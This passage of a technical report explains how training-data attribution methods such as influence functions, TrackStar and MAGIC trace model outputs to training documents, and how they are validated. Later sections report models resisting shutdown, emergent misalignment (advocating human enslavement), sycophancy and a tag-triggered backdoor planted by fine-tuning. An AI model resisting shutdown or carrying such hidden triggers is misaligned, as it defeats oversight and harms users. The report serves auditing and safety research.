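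In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF further by using only the last four blocks of layers and dropping the curvature correction. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They argue that curvature is unnecessary when the scores only have to rank documents. But curvature can change the ranking, as the two-weight example showed, so a researcher would need to check for each use whether the correction can be dropped.

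### Storage for a billion documents

The table below assumes two bytes per number, a 32-by-32 projection for LoGra and LoRIF, and a model with 560 weight matrices, as in the 110-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen. The full gradient is for a model with a trillion weights.

| Stored form | Numbers per document | Size per document | Size for a billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 2 billion TB |
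| LoGra | 573,440 | 1.1 MB | 1,147 TB |
| TrackStar | 65,536 | 131 KB | 131 TB |
| LoRIF | 35,840 | 72 KB | 72 TB |

An AI company could easily store any of the three compressed forms, though it would probably need more space in practice. Li and colleagues' best results on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, came from a larger projection that took about 380 kilobytes per example, or 380 terabytes for a billion examples. A frontier corpus may also hold more than a billion passages. Ten trillion tokens, for example, would make about 20 billion passages of 512 tokens each.

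A larger index takes more storage and also slows each query, because the computer has to read the whole index to answer it. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, LoGra spent 96 percent of its time loading gradients.

### Software for computing the gradients

Even with compression, the company has to compute a gradient for every document in the corpus once. The fastest software for this appears to be dattri-LLM, from the University of Illinois and Google. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, report that it processed on average 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest competing library. It handled models of up to 110 billion weights on four H200 GPUs. Part of the speed comes from choosing, for each layer, whether to keep the activations and output rates separate or multiply them into a full gradient. Both forms give the same score, but one can take far less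 computation. The comparison somewhat favors dattri-LLM because two of the competing libraries ran curvature methods without projection. It was on average 3.8 times as fast on those methods as LogIX, which used the same compression, on models of up to 32 billion weights.

For a model with 110 billion weights, dattri-LLM running on four GPUs scored 6.9 sequences per second using dot products and 5.6 using EK-FAC, with each sequence 512 tokens long. At the faster rate, a billion sequences would take about 4.6 years, or about 16 hours on 10,000 GPUs if the speed scaled perfectly. The test covered only 512 sequences, so it doesn't show that the software would keep this pace over a whole corpus, but the amount of computation is within reach of a frontier company.

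Liu and colleagues also made it possible to save per-example gradients during ordinary training without changing the training code, so a company could avoid some of the extra pass. But the weights change throughout training, so gradients saved this way come from many versions of the model. They suit methods that follow training over time, such as TracIn, better than methods that compare all gradients at the final checkpoint.

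Bergson, an open-source library from the nonprofit EleutherAI, implements many of these methods. It can build a gradient index on disk and search it exactly or approximately, which is faster. It can also score documents as it computes their gradients and save only the scores. This takes little storage and needs no compression, but each new question requires computing the gradients again.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on GPT-2 by retraining it 400 times on parts of its fine-tuning data. TrackStar's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the results, and EK-FAC's had 0.26. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, reached 0.39, and MAGIC, which works backward through every step of training, reached 0.98. SOURCE and MAGIC both need checkpoints from during training. With open models such as Llama, where only the final weights are public, outsiders can therefore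 use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Tracing facts through 365 million passages

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus without filtering it first. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of English web text containing 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. The gradient index took up 87 terabytes. They then searched for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and compared TrackStar with two methods that don't use the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and Gecko compares the meanings of texts.

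| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce it. The passages TrackStar found often supported an answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top result said he was born in Amsterdam. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a professor named Alemayehu who writes on Ethiopian human rights. The model may have been guessing from the name. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about games for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

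The second measure somewhat favors gradient methods because it takes one gradient step from the final checkpoint, which is close to what a gradient score predicts. It doesn't test what would have happened if the passage had been missing from training, which Chang and colleagues considered impractical at this scale. Still, the gap is informative. In a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose. For an auditor checking whether a fact appears in the training data, text search is the better choice, and it requires the corpus but no gradients. Gradients are more useful for investigating why the model gives an answer.

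In the same search of 19.6 million sentences, TRAK found almost nothing, although it did about as well as its developers had reported when it had to pick the right sentences out of only about 300. Chang and colleagues blamed the failure mainly on how TRAK handles texts with many tokens and on the fact that it doesn't rescale gradients to equal length. Without rescaling, long, irrelevant passages tend to rank near the top because their gradients are large. Rescaling alone raised the score of a plain dot product from 0.35 to 0.65 points, and adding curvature raised it to 0.85.

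As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, so the two kinds of result became more similar. If this continues, people may find it easier to recognize the most influential documents for a frontier model as relevant, though the largest model in the study had only 8 billion weights.

### Reasoning from procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied larger models but searched less text. They used EK-FAC on two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple multi-step math questions. Because they didn't compress the documents' gradients, memory limited them to about 80 questions, whereas Chang and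 colleagues could ask thousands using a stored index.

They wanted to know whether the models retrieve answers to math problems from their training data or apply a general method. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For math questions, the answer appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though, they found answers to reasoning steps in ranked documents outside the top 500.

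The influential documents for math questions tended to show how to solve the problem. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. For all 20 in the larger model and 16 in the smaller one, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. To check whether the math questions' similar wording explained the correlation, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the math questions but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

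These results support the view that the models learned procedures. However, the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, and the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, because the influential documents they found were so relevant. Their analysis also ignored the attention layers and the fine-tuning data. The tasks were much easier than the math that current models can do. Searching a compressed index of the full corpus could settle whether the sample missed important documents, but it would rank documents less accurately.

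### Working backward from the answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid computing gradients for individual training documents when they search. The influence formula gives the same number whichever of the two gradients comes first, so training on a document should change the loss on an answer about as much as training on the answer changes the loss on the document. They therefore train on the answer and look for the documents whose loss changes most:

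1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for ten steps to make the answer more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. In both, divide each weight's gradient by a measure of how much the training data depends on that weight, as a rough correction for curvature.
3. Measure the loss of both copies on every training text.
4. Rank the texts by the size of the difference between the two losses.

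They tested this on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. They scored each method by taking one training step on its top texts and measuring the percentage by which the answer's probability rose or fell. With the top ten texts on Wikipedia, the probability changed by 78 percent for their method, 57 percent for BM25 and 9 percent for both TrackStar and randomly chosen texts. Their method also came first on the books. When they removed its top texts from the books and retrained the model, the loss on the answers rose more than when they removed the other methods' top texts, though they tried this on only four answers.

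TrackStar's poor result is hard to reconcile with its success on C4. Berdoz and colleagues left out the correction for what the questions have in common, but Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar worked fairly well without it. Berdoz and colleagues also used tiny models, so their result may not carry over to larger ones. The ranking uses only the size of the change in loss, so it doesn't show whether a text made the answer more or less likely.

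For a single answer, the reverse method takes about two-thirds of the computation needed to build a gradient index. It runs two forward passes on every document instead of a forward and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. But the index can be reused for any number of later answers, while the reverse method has to start again for each one.

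An outside researcher could use this method without access to per-example gradients, but the company would have to let them train copies of the model toward and away from a chosen answer, using a correction that the company computes once from gradients on the training data. The company would also have to report each copy's loss on every training text. Current fine-tuning services offer only training toward an answer, without the correction or a separate loss for each text. The researcher would also need the training text, or at least permission to read the highest-ranked passages.

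## Testing whether an attribution is right

A high score for a document implies that a model trained without it would be less likely to give the answer. Researchers can check this by training such a model. The three main ways to do so take from one extra training run to several hundred.

### Retraining without some of the data

In leave-one-out retraining, the researcher removes one document, retrains the model and measures how the answer's probability changes. In theory, influence functions estimate this change. Each run tests only one document, and its effect is usually small enough that it can be hidden by random variation between runs. Even with identical data, two runs produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the data differ.

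Training for longer has a similar effect. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) took a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and trained it for two more passes without removing any. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on another rose by 0.066. If they had removed a photograph first, they might have attributed those changes to its removal.

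A second test removes the top-ranked documents together and compares the result with that of removing the same number of random documents. Removing several documents has a larger effect than removing one, so two training runs can give a rough result for one answer. But the test covers only the top of the ranking, and it can fail even when the ranking is right, because if a thousand documents state a fact, removing the top ten may change nothing.

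The third test, the linear datamodeling score, takes many more training runs. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the attribution scores predict how the model's answer changes between subsets. The test is called "linear" because the predicted effect of removing several documents is the sum of the effects predicted for each one.

### A worked example of the score

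Suppose a training set has four documents. For one answer, a method gives A a score of 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.1 and D −0.2. Leaving documents out should change the answer's log-probability by the sum of their scores with the sign reversed. The researcher trains four models, each without two of the documents:

| Left out | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
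| A and B | −0.8 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | −0.4 | −0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | −0.3 | −0.35 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | +0.1 | +0.05 | 4 | 4 |

The score is the Spearman correlation, which compares the two columns of ranks. The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. For four subsets, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Researchers usually average this score over many answers.

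Four subsets are far too few. Of the 24 possible orders, four would score 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would score that well one time in six. This is why the GPT-2 comparison in the last section used 400 retrained models. The same trained models can be used to test any number of answers and methods, whereas the removal test needs a new training run for each ranking.

The score doesn't reflect the size of the predictions, so multiplying every predicted change by ten would still give 0.8. It measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing random groups of documents, so a method can score well and still rank the wrong document first.

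### Fragile scores in deep networks

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on image classifiers of increasing size. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for a test image. They removed these one at a time, continued training from the finished weights for 6 percent of the original number of steps, and compared the measured effect of each removal with the image's score.

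The match was good for small networks and poor for large ones. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For a test image with a typical loss, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.19 on the digits and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images.

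The correlation also varied with the training method, the network's width and the test image. On a very small network, it was 0.97 when training used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Within one small network, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the test image, so a good result for one answer is weak evidence that a method works for another.

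Basu and colleagues partly blamed the curvature of the loss, which grew as they added layers. Influence functions extrapolate in a straight line from a tiny change, so they work badly where the loss curves sharply. Using the exact curvature instead of an approximation helped only a little in the small networks where they could try it.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Juhan Bae and colleagues gave a different explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on tasks ranging from regression to language modeling. They then divided the difference between the influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

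1. Retraining from scratch can end at different weights than continuing from the finished model. Suppose a model adds up two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If both inputs are 1 and the target is 3, the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both fit perfectly. For a test with inputs 1 and 0, they predict 1 and 2.
2. Damping keeps the estimate close to the finished weights, and ordinary retraining has no such restriction.
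3. The finished model may not have reached the lowest loss, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
4. The formula assumes that the effect of removing an example grows in a straight line.
5. The researcher can only approximate the inverse curvature.

The one-weight model shows how large the third part can be. Its average loss on the two training examples is lowest at w = 2.8. Suppose training stopped early, at w = 2.5. Removing the second example (input 1, target 1) and then finishing training raises the weight by 0.5, to 3.0. But finishing training with both examples would have raised it by 0.3 anyway, so the removal accounts for only 0.2. The influence formula, applied at 2.5, multiplies the example's share of the average loss (0.5) by its gradient (3) and divides by the curvature (10), which gives 0.15.

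In nearly all the neural networks Bae and colleagues studied, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. They therefore argued that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They defined that question with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Anthropic's researchers later used to check their own scores. For removing one of N examples, it gives the weights that minimize

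(average change in the training outputs) − (1/N) × (loss on the removed example) + (λ/2) × (distance the weights move)²

Here λ is the damping. The first term compares the new outputs with the finished model's outputs instead of the correct answers. This comparison is called a Bregman divergence, and for squared error it is the squared difference between the two. Without the removal, the best choice would be to leave the model unchanged, so unfinished training doesn't affect the result. In the example, with no damping, the expression is 5(w − 2.5)² − 0.5(w − 1)². It is lowest at about w = 2.67, a rise of 0.17, which is close to the estimate of 0.15.

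On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues measured how well influence estimates matched each kind of retraining, again using Spearman correlation:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

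This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real, but for many audits the first column is what matters. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for jobs such as finding mislabeled examples, which seems right. But someone who wants to know whether a model would still resist shutdown if its developer had left certain stories out of the training data needs to know what retraining without them would do.

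Researchers still disagree about what causes the fragility. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues saw no strong effect of network depth. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that weight decay doesn't always help, and they attributed part of the poor match to how researchers validate the scores.

*Better Hessians Matter* found that more accurate curvature estimates consistently gave more accurate attribution scores on small networks that read 8-by-8-pixel digits. Most of the lost accuracy came from K-FAC's estimates of the curvature along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects. The gain may not carry over to language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction on models similar to GPT-2, although it used compressed gradients.

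### Failures in fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. In one test, they fine-tuned on a mix of harmless examples and 20 examples of harmful requests and answers, then prompted the model to give other harmful answers. They counted an attribution method as correct if it ranked a harmful training example first.

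| Method | Llama 2, half harmful | Llama 2, 8% harmful | Mistral, half harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients without curvature | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

DataInf is a fast influence method for models fine-tuned through small adapters. RepSim uses no gradients and compares the model's internal activations on two texts. When 8 percent of the examples were harmful, all three gradient methods did worse on Llama 2 than picking an example at random, which would have been right 8 percent of the time. This suggests a systematic bias toward certain harmless examples. For an answer about insider trading, two of the three ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

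Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, instead of retraining the model without each example. In this test, the assumption holds for the harmful examples as a group, because Llama 2 complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with 0.5 percent after training on harmless examples alone.

The assumption is weaker in their other tests, where they expected the most influential example to belong to the same category as the query. For sentences expressing five different emotions, the gradient methods were right 27 to 33 percent of the time on Llama 2, while RepSim was right 88.5 percent of the time. On arithmetic problems, every method reached at least 94 percent on both models. Two examples can share a category without one having much effect on the other. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples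 each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results on emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

They suggest three causes. First, with so many weights, damping can overwhelm the estimated curvature, so the method does little more than compare gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, they argue that changes in the weights don't correspond to changes in behavior, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance. The third argument is the weakest, because an influence score depends on the direction in which the weights move, and two moves of the same length can affect an answer very differently.

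Li and colleagues didn't test the influence method EK-FAC, but they showed that some widely used gradient methods can miss the cause of a harmful behavior even in a dataset of 250 examples.

### Matching form instead of content

Gradient methods may also favor examples that resemble the answer in format. Datasets about similar subjects often share a format, so it is hard to tell whether the gradients reflect subject or format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting five question sets in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, a structured data format. They computed 64 gradients for each of the 35 resulting datasets.

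The measure of similarity was the cosine, which is 1 for gradients pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, with a correction for how much the gradients varied within each dataset. Datasets with different questions but the same kind of answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, while datasets with the same questions but different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0, no more than datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held across eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights, and from early in pretraining onward.

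Kim and colleagues found the same bias in data selected by LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning examples. When LESS selected data for a multiple-choice test, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool.

The scores may still be accurate as predictions. Training on single-letter answers may well make another single-letter answer more likely, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the right format often improve test results. But the study undermines the inference that a high-scoring example taught the model the relevant knowledge or skill. It covers only fine-tuning examples and gradients without curvature. Methods such as TrackStar, which reduce the weight of what the queries have in common, may be less affected.

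Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences to reduce this problem. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without sentences containing a grammatical pattern or fact. They confirmed that only the first model had learned it, then checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores. For grammar, they compared pairs such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars." Subtracting a training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one cancels much of what the two have in common. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what the researchers had removed.

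### How far the methods agree

If different methods picked out the same documents, that might give some reassurance without any retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. For each combination of model and task, the researchers compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents.

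Methods of different types mostly disagreed. Rankings from gradient methods and embedding models had a negligible correlation. In a second test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same type. When the types differed, only pairs of a word-based method and an embedding method exceeded 65 percent.

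They also found that rankings from gradients with and without curvature barely correlated on average, although one predicted the other well in the second test. They take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. But the second test fits a separate model for each answer, and that model can reverse the order, so curvature probably preserved much of the order for some answers and reversed it for others. An auditor using a method that reversed the order would see the documents that made the answer less likely.

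The study has no retraining results, so it can't show which methods are right. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw, such as a bias toward matching formats.

### Differentiating through training

Most attribution methods use gradients from the finished model or a few checkpoints. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which did best in the GPT-2 comparison in the last section, instead follows the effect of each example through every training step. It gives every example an importance of 1, where 0 would mean removing it, and calculates how the loss on the answer changes as each importance changes. The calculation starts from the finished model and works backward through training, much as backpropagation works backward through layers.

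Suppose the one-weight model starts at w = 2 and takes one step on the first example and then one on the second, with a learning rate of 0.01. The first step adds 0.18, giving 2.18. The second multiplies the weight by 0.98 and adds 0.02, giving about 2.156. The first example's effect on the final weight is therefore 0.98 × 0.18, or about 0.176. Skipping the first step gives a final weight of 1.98, which is lower by exactly that amount. The gradient at the final weight wouldn't by itself show that the second step had reduced the first example's effect.

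Ilyas and Engstrom measured linear datamodeling scores after removing random 1 percent subsets of the training data. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a Google model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, and TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed larger shares of the data, because it also extrapolates linearly.

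The MAGIC experiments used the same starting weights and data order in every run. This lets MAGIC predict what would have happened to one particular model. TRAK and EK-FAC predict the average result over many random runs, so the comparison is harder for them. Still, the results show that much of the error in earlier methods came from how they approximate training, and that better approximations can remove it.

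In addition to ordinary access to gradients, MAGIC needs the exact batch of examples and update rule for every training step, along with the model's full state at that step. The state includes the running averages kept for each weight by the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. The company could save some of these states and recompute the rest. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance causes only a small change in these gradients. Many standard setups aren't smooth. One fix is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to data used before that point.

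The calculation also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the researcher has to repeat it for every answer. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by combining the gradients of several answers and following the combination backward once. They estimate each answer's result from a limited number of these passes. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. For a frontier model's pretraining, even one pass would take more computation than training the model did. MAGIC is more realistic for fine-tuning, and for checking less computationally demanding methods on small models.

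### Judging an attribution without retraining the model

Outsiders can't retrain a closed frontier model, and its developer is unlikely to repeat pretraining to check an attribution. A reader can still look for a linear datamodeling score on a smaller model, using the same compression, damping and layers as the published attribution. The reader can also check how many models were retrained and how a plain text search scored on the same subsets. Scores of 0.3 to 0.4, which the better of the compressed methods reach on GPT-2, can support a claim about what kinds of document matter, but they are too low to show that the first document on a list matters more than the fifth.

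Fine-tuning takes far less compute to repeat than pretraining. If a behavior is attributed to fine-tuning data, the company should be able to remove the top-ranked examples and train again, as researchers have done with misaligned models. For comparison, it should also train once with random examples removed and once with low-scoring examples removed that match the top-ranked ones in format and length. Without the matched comparison, the result may only show that the model learned a format.

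For pretraining data, a researcher can score documents against two answers with nearly identical wording but opposite meanings, such as "I do not consent to being shut down" and "I consent to being shut down." Documents that score highly for both probably share only a topic or style with the answer. This test requires computing only one more gradient, for the second answer. Agreement from a second gradient method adds little support, since both methods may have the same bias. A method based on activations or text gives a more independent check.

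By these standards, the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues gives some support to the claim that stories about machines facing shutdown made its largest model more likely to refuse shutdown. It doesn't show that the refusal depended on any one story. Few texts in the study scored above 0.1, and by the influence formula, removing a text with that score would make the model's answer about 10 percent less likely. Random differences between two training runs could easily hide a change that small.

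## Tracing unwanted behavior to fine-tuning data

In 2026, several groups used training-data attribution to look for the fine-tuning examples that cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models' answers included arguments for enslaving humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching.

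Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice. A leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones. The effect makes attribution difficult because a harmful answer may share no words or subject with the examples that caused it. If fine-tuning on Python functions leads a model to say that humans should be enslaved, searching those functions for text about enslaving humans would find nothing.

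### From a single answer to a behavior

The influence functions described so far trace one answer at a time. A behavior such as giving harmful advice shows up in many answers, and the gradient of any one of them also reflects its wording and format. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) combined the gradients of many answers. They sampled ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions and had another language model rate how well aligned each answer was. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question, so three answers rated 1, 4 and 7 would get weights of −3, 0 and 3. Because bad and good answers get opposite signs, anything they share, such as being in English or offering advice, cancels out.

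Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction inside the model. Researchers can find a direction for a trait such as "evil" by comparing one layer's average activations on text that shows the trait with those on text that doesn't. The dot product of the activations and the direction measures how strongly the trait is present. For activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Backpropagation can start from this number instead of the loss, with 0.6 and 0.8 as the starting rates, and gives the rate at which the trait's strength changes with each weight. The rest of the formula stays the same:

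concept influence = −(gradient of the trait's strength) · H⁻¹ · (training example's gradient)

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on the example strengthens the trait. The researcher still has to run the model on some text to get activations. For this text, Kowal and colleagues used the answers in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most clearly.

Both groups checked their scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. They also removed the lowest-scoring examples, which should have the opposite effect.

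### What Concept Influence found

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school math problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. A language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers estimated curvature with EK-FAC for both Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions.

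Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on both traits. Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. When Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen on the insecure code, its evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with only the selected examples.

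One example suggests why the direction helps. When asked about revenge, the fine-tuned Qwen recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can often recognize, to group the training examples by topic. With ordinary influence functions, the most influential groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and nearly all of the influence came from the harmful half of the data.

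An auditor may not know which trait to look for. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model with 33 million weights to produce hostile text whenever its prompt contained a certain tag. They compared the model's features before and after training, identified the new ones without using the tag, and ranked the training examples by how well they matched those features. The ranking scored 0.946 for finding the examples that had planted the behavior, where 1 is perfect. A frontier model has far more features, and ordinary fine-tuning would change many of them for harmless reasons.

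### Faster methods that use activations

Kowal and colleagues also showed how to simplify the formula until it needs no gradients:

1. Drop the curvature, which leaves a dot product of two gradients.
2. Ignore how the weights connect the test text to the training example. This leaves the trait direction multiplied by the rate at which the example's loss changes with the activations at that layer.
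3. Replace that rate with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer the model would have written itself. This is an existing method called projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score, called a vector filter, is then just the strength of the trait in the training answer.

The last step can change the ranking. Suppose the trait has a strength of 5 in one training answer and 4.5 in the model's own answer to the same prompt. For another prompt, the strengths are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, even though that answer would teach the model little. Projection difference gives 0.5 and 3, so it ranks the second higher.

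| Method | What it needs from the model | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Parameter gradients and curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Influence functions | Parameter gradients and curvature | 1,161 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations and the model's own answers | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Activations | 57 seconds |

The vector filter was 20.4 times as fast as influence functions. These times exclude estimating the curvature, so the true gap is larger. But steps 2 and 3 discard a lot, so the result is at best a rough approximation. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the trait, as with extreme opinions and the evil trait. On the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

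On real data, the vector filter worked best, though it needed the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8.

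### When every example is bad

In the four mixed datasets, a method can do well just by telling bad examples from good ones. An ordinary content filter might do that too, but Kowal and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison. Paulo and colleagues included one and used datasets in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the adapter's starting weights and the data order.

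| Fifth of the data removed | Ranked by influence (EK-FAC) | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | about 40% misaligned | no significant change |
| Lowest-scoring | almost 55% misaligned | about 47% misaligned |

WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. It correctly classified all the examples as unsafe, but its confidence poorly predicted how much each one contributed. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the result.

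Influence scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten groups by score and trained on each one, higher-scoring groups generally produced more misalignment. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom group lowered it by about 20. Leaving out curvature made the scores only slightly less accurate.

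Tracing gives little help to a developer who wants to prevent the behavior. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data still left about 40 percent of answers misaligned, and training on a random 5 percent of the data produced about the same rate as training on all of it. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard, but WildGuard would work better for a developer who only wanted to remove all the bad advice.

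The scores also didn't show why some examples are influential. High-scoring examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence. Part of the difference may come from how well each example teaches the narrow task. After training on the lowest-scoring fifth, the model gave bad career advice just under 80 percent of the time, down from about 95 percent.

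### Data that looks harmless

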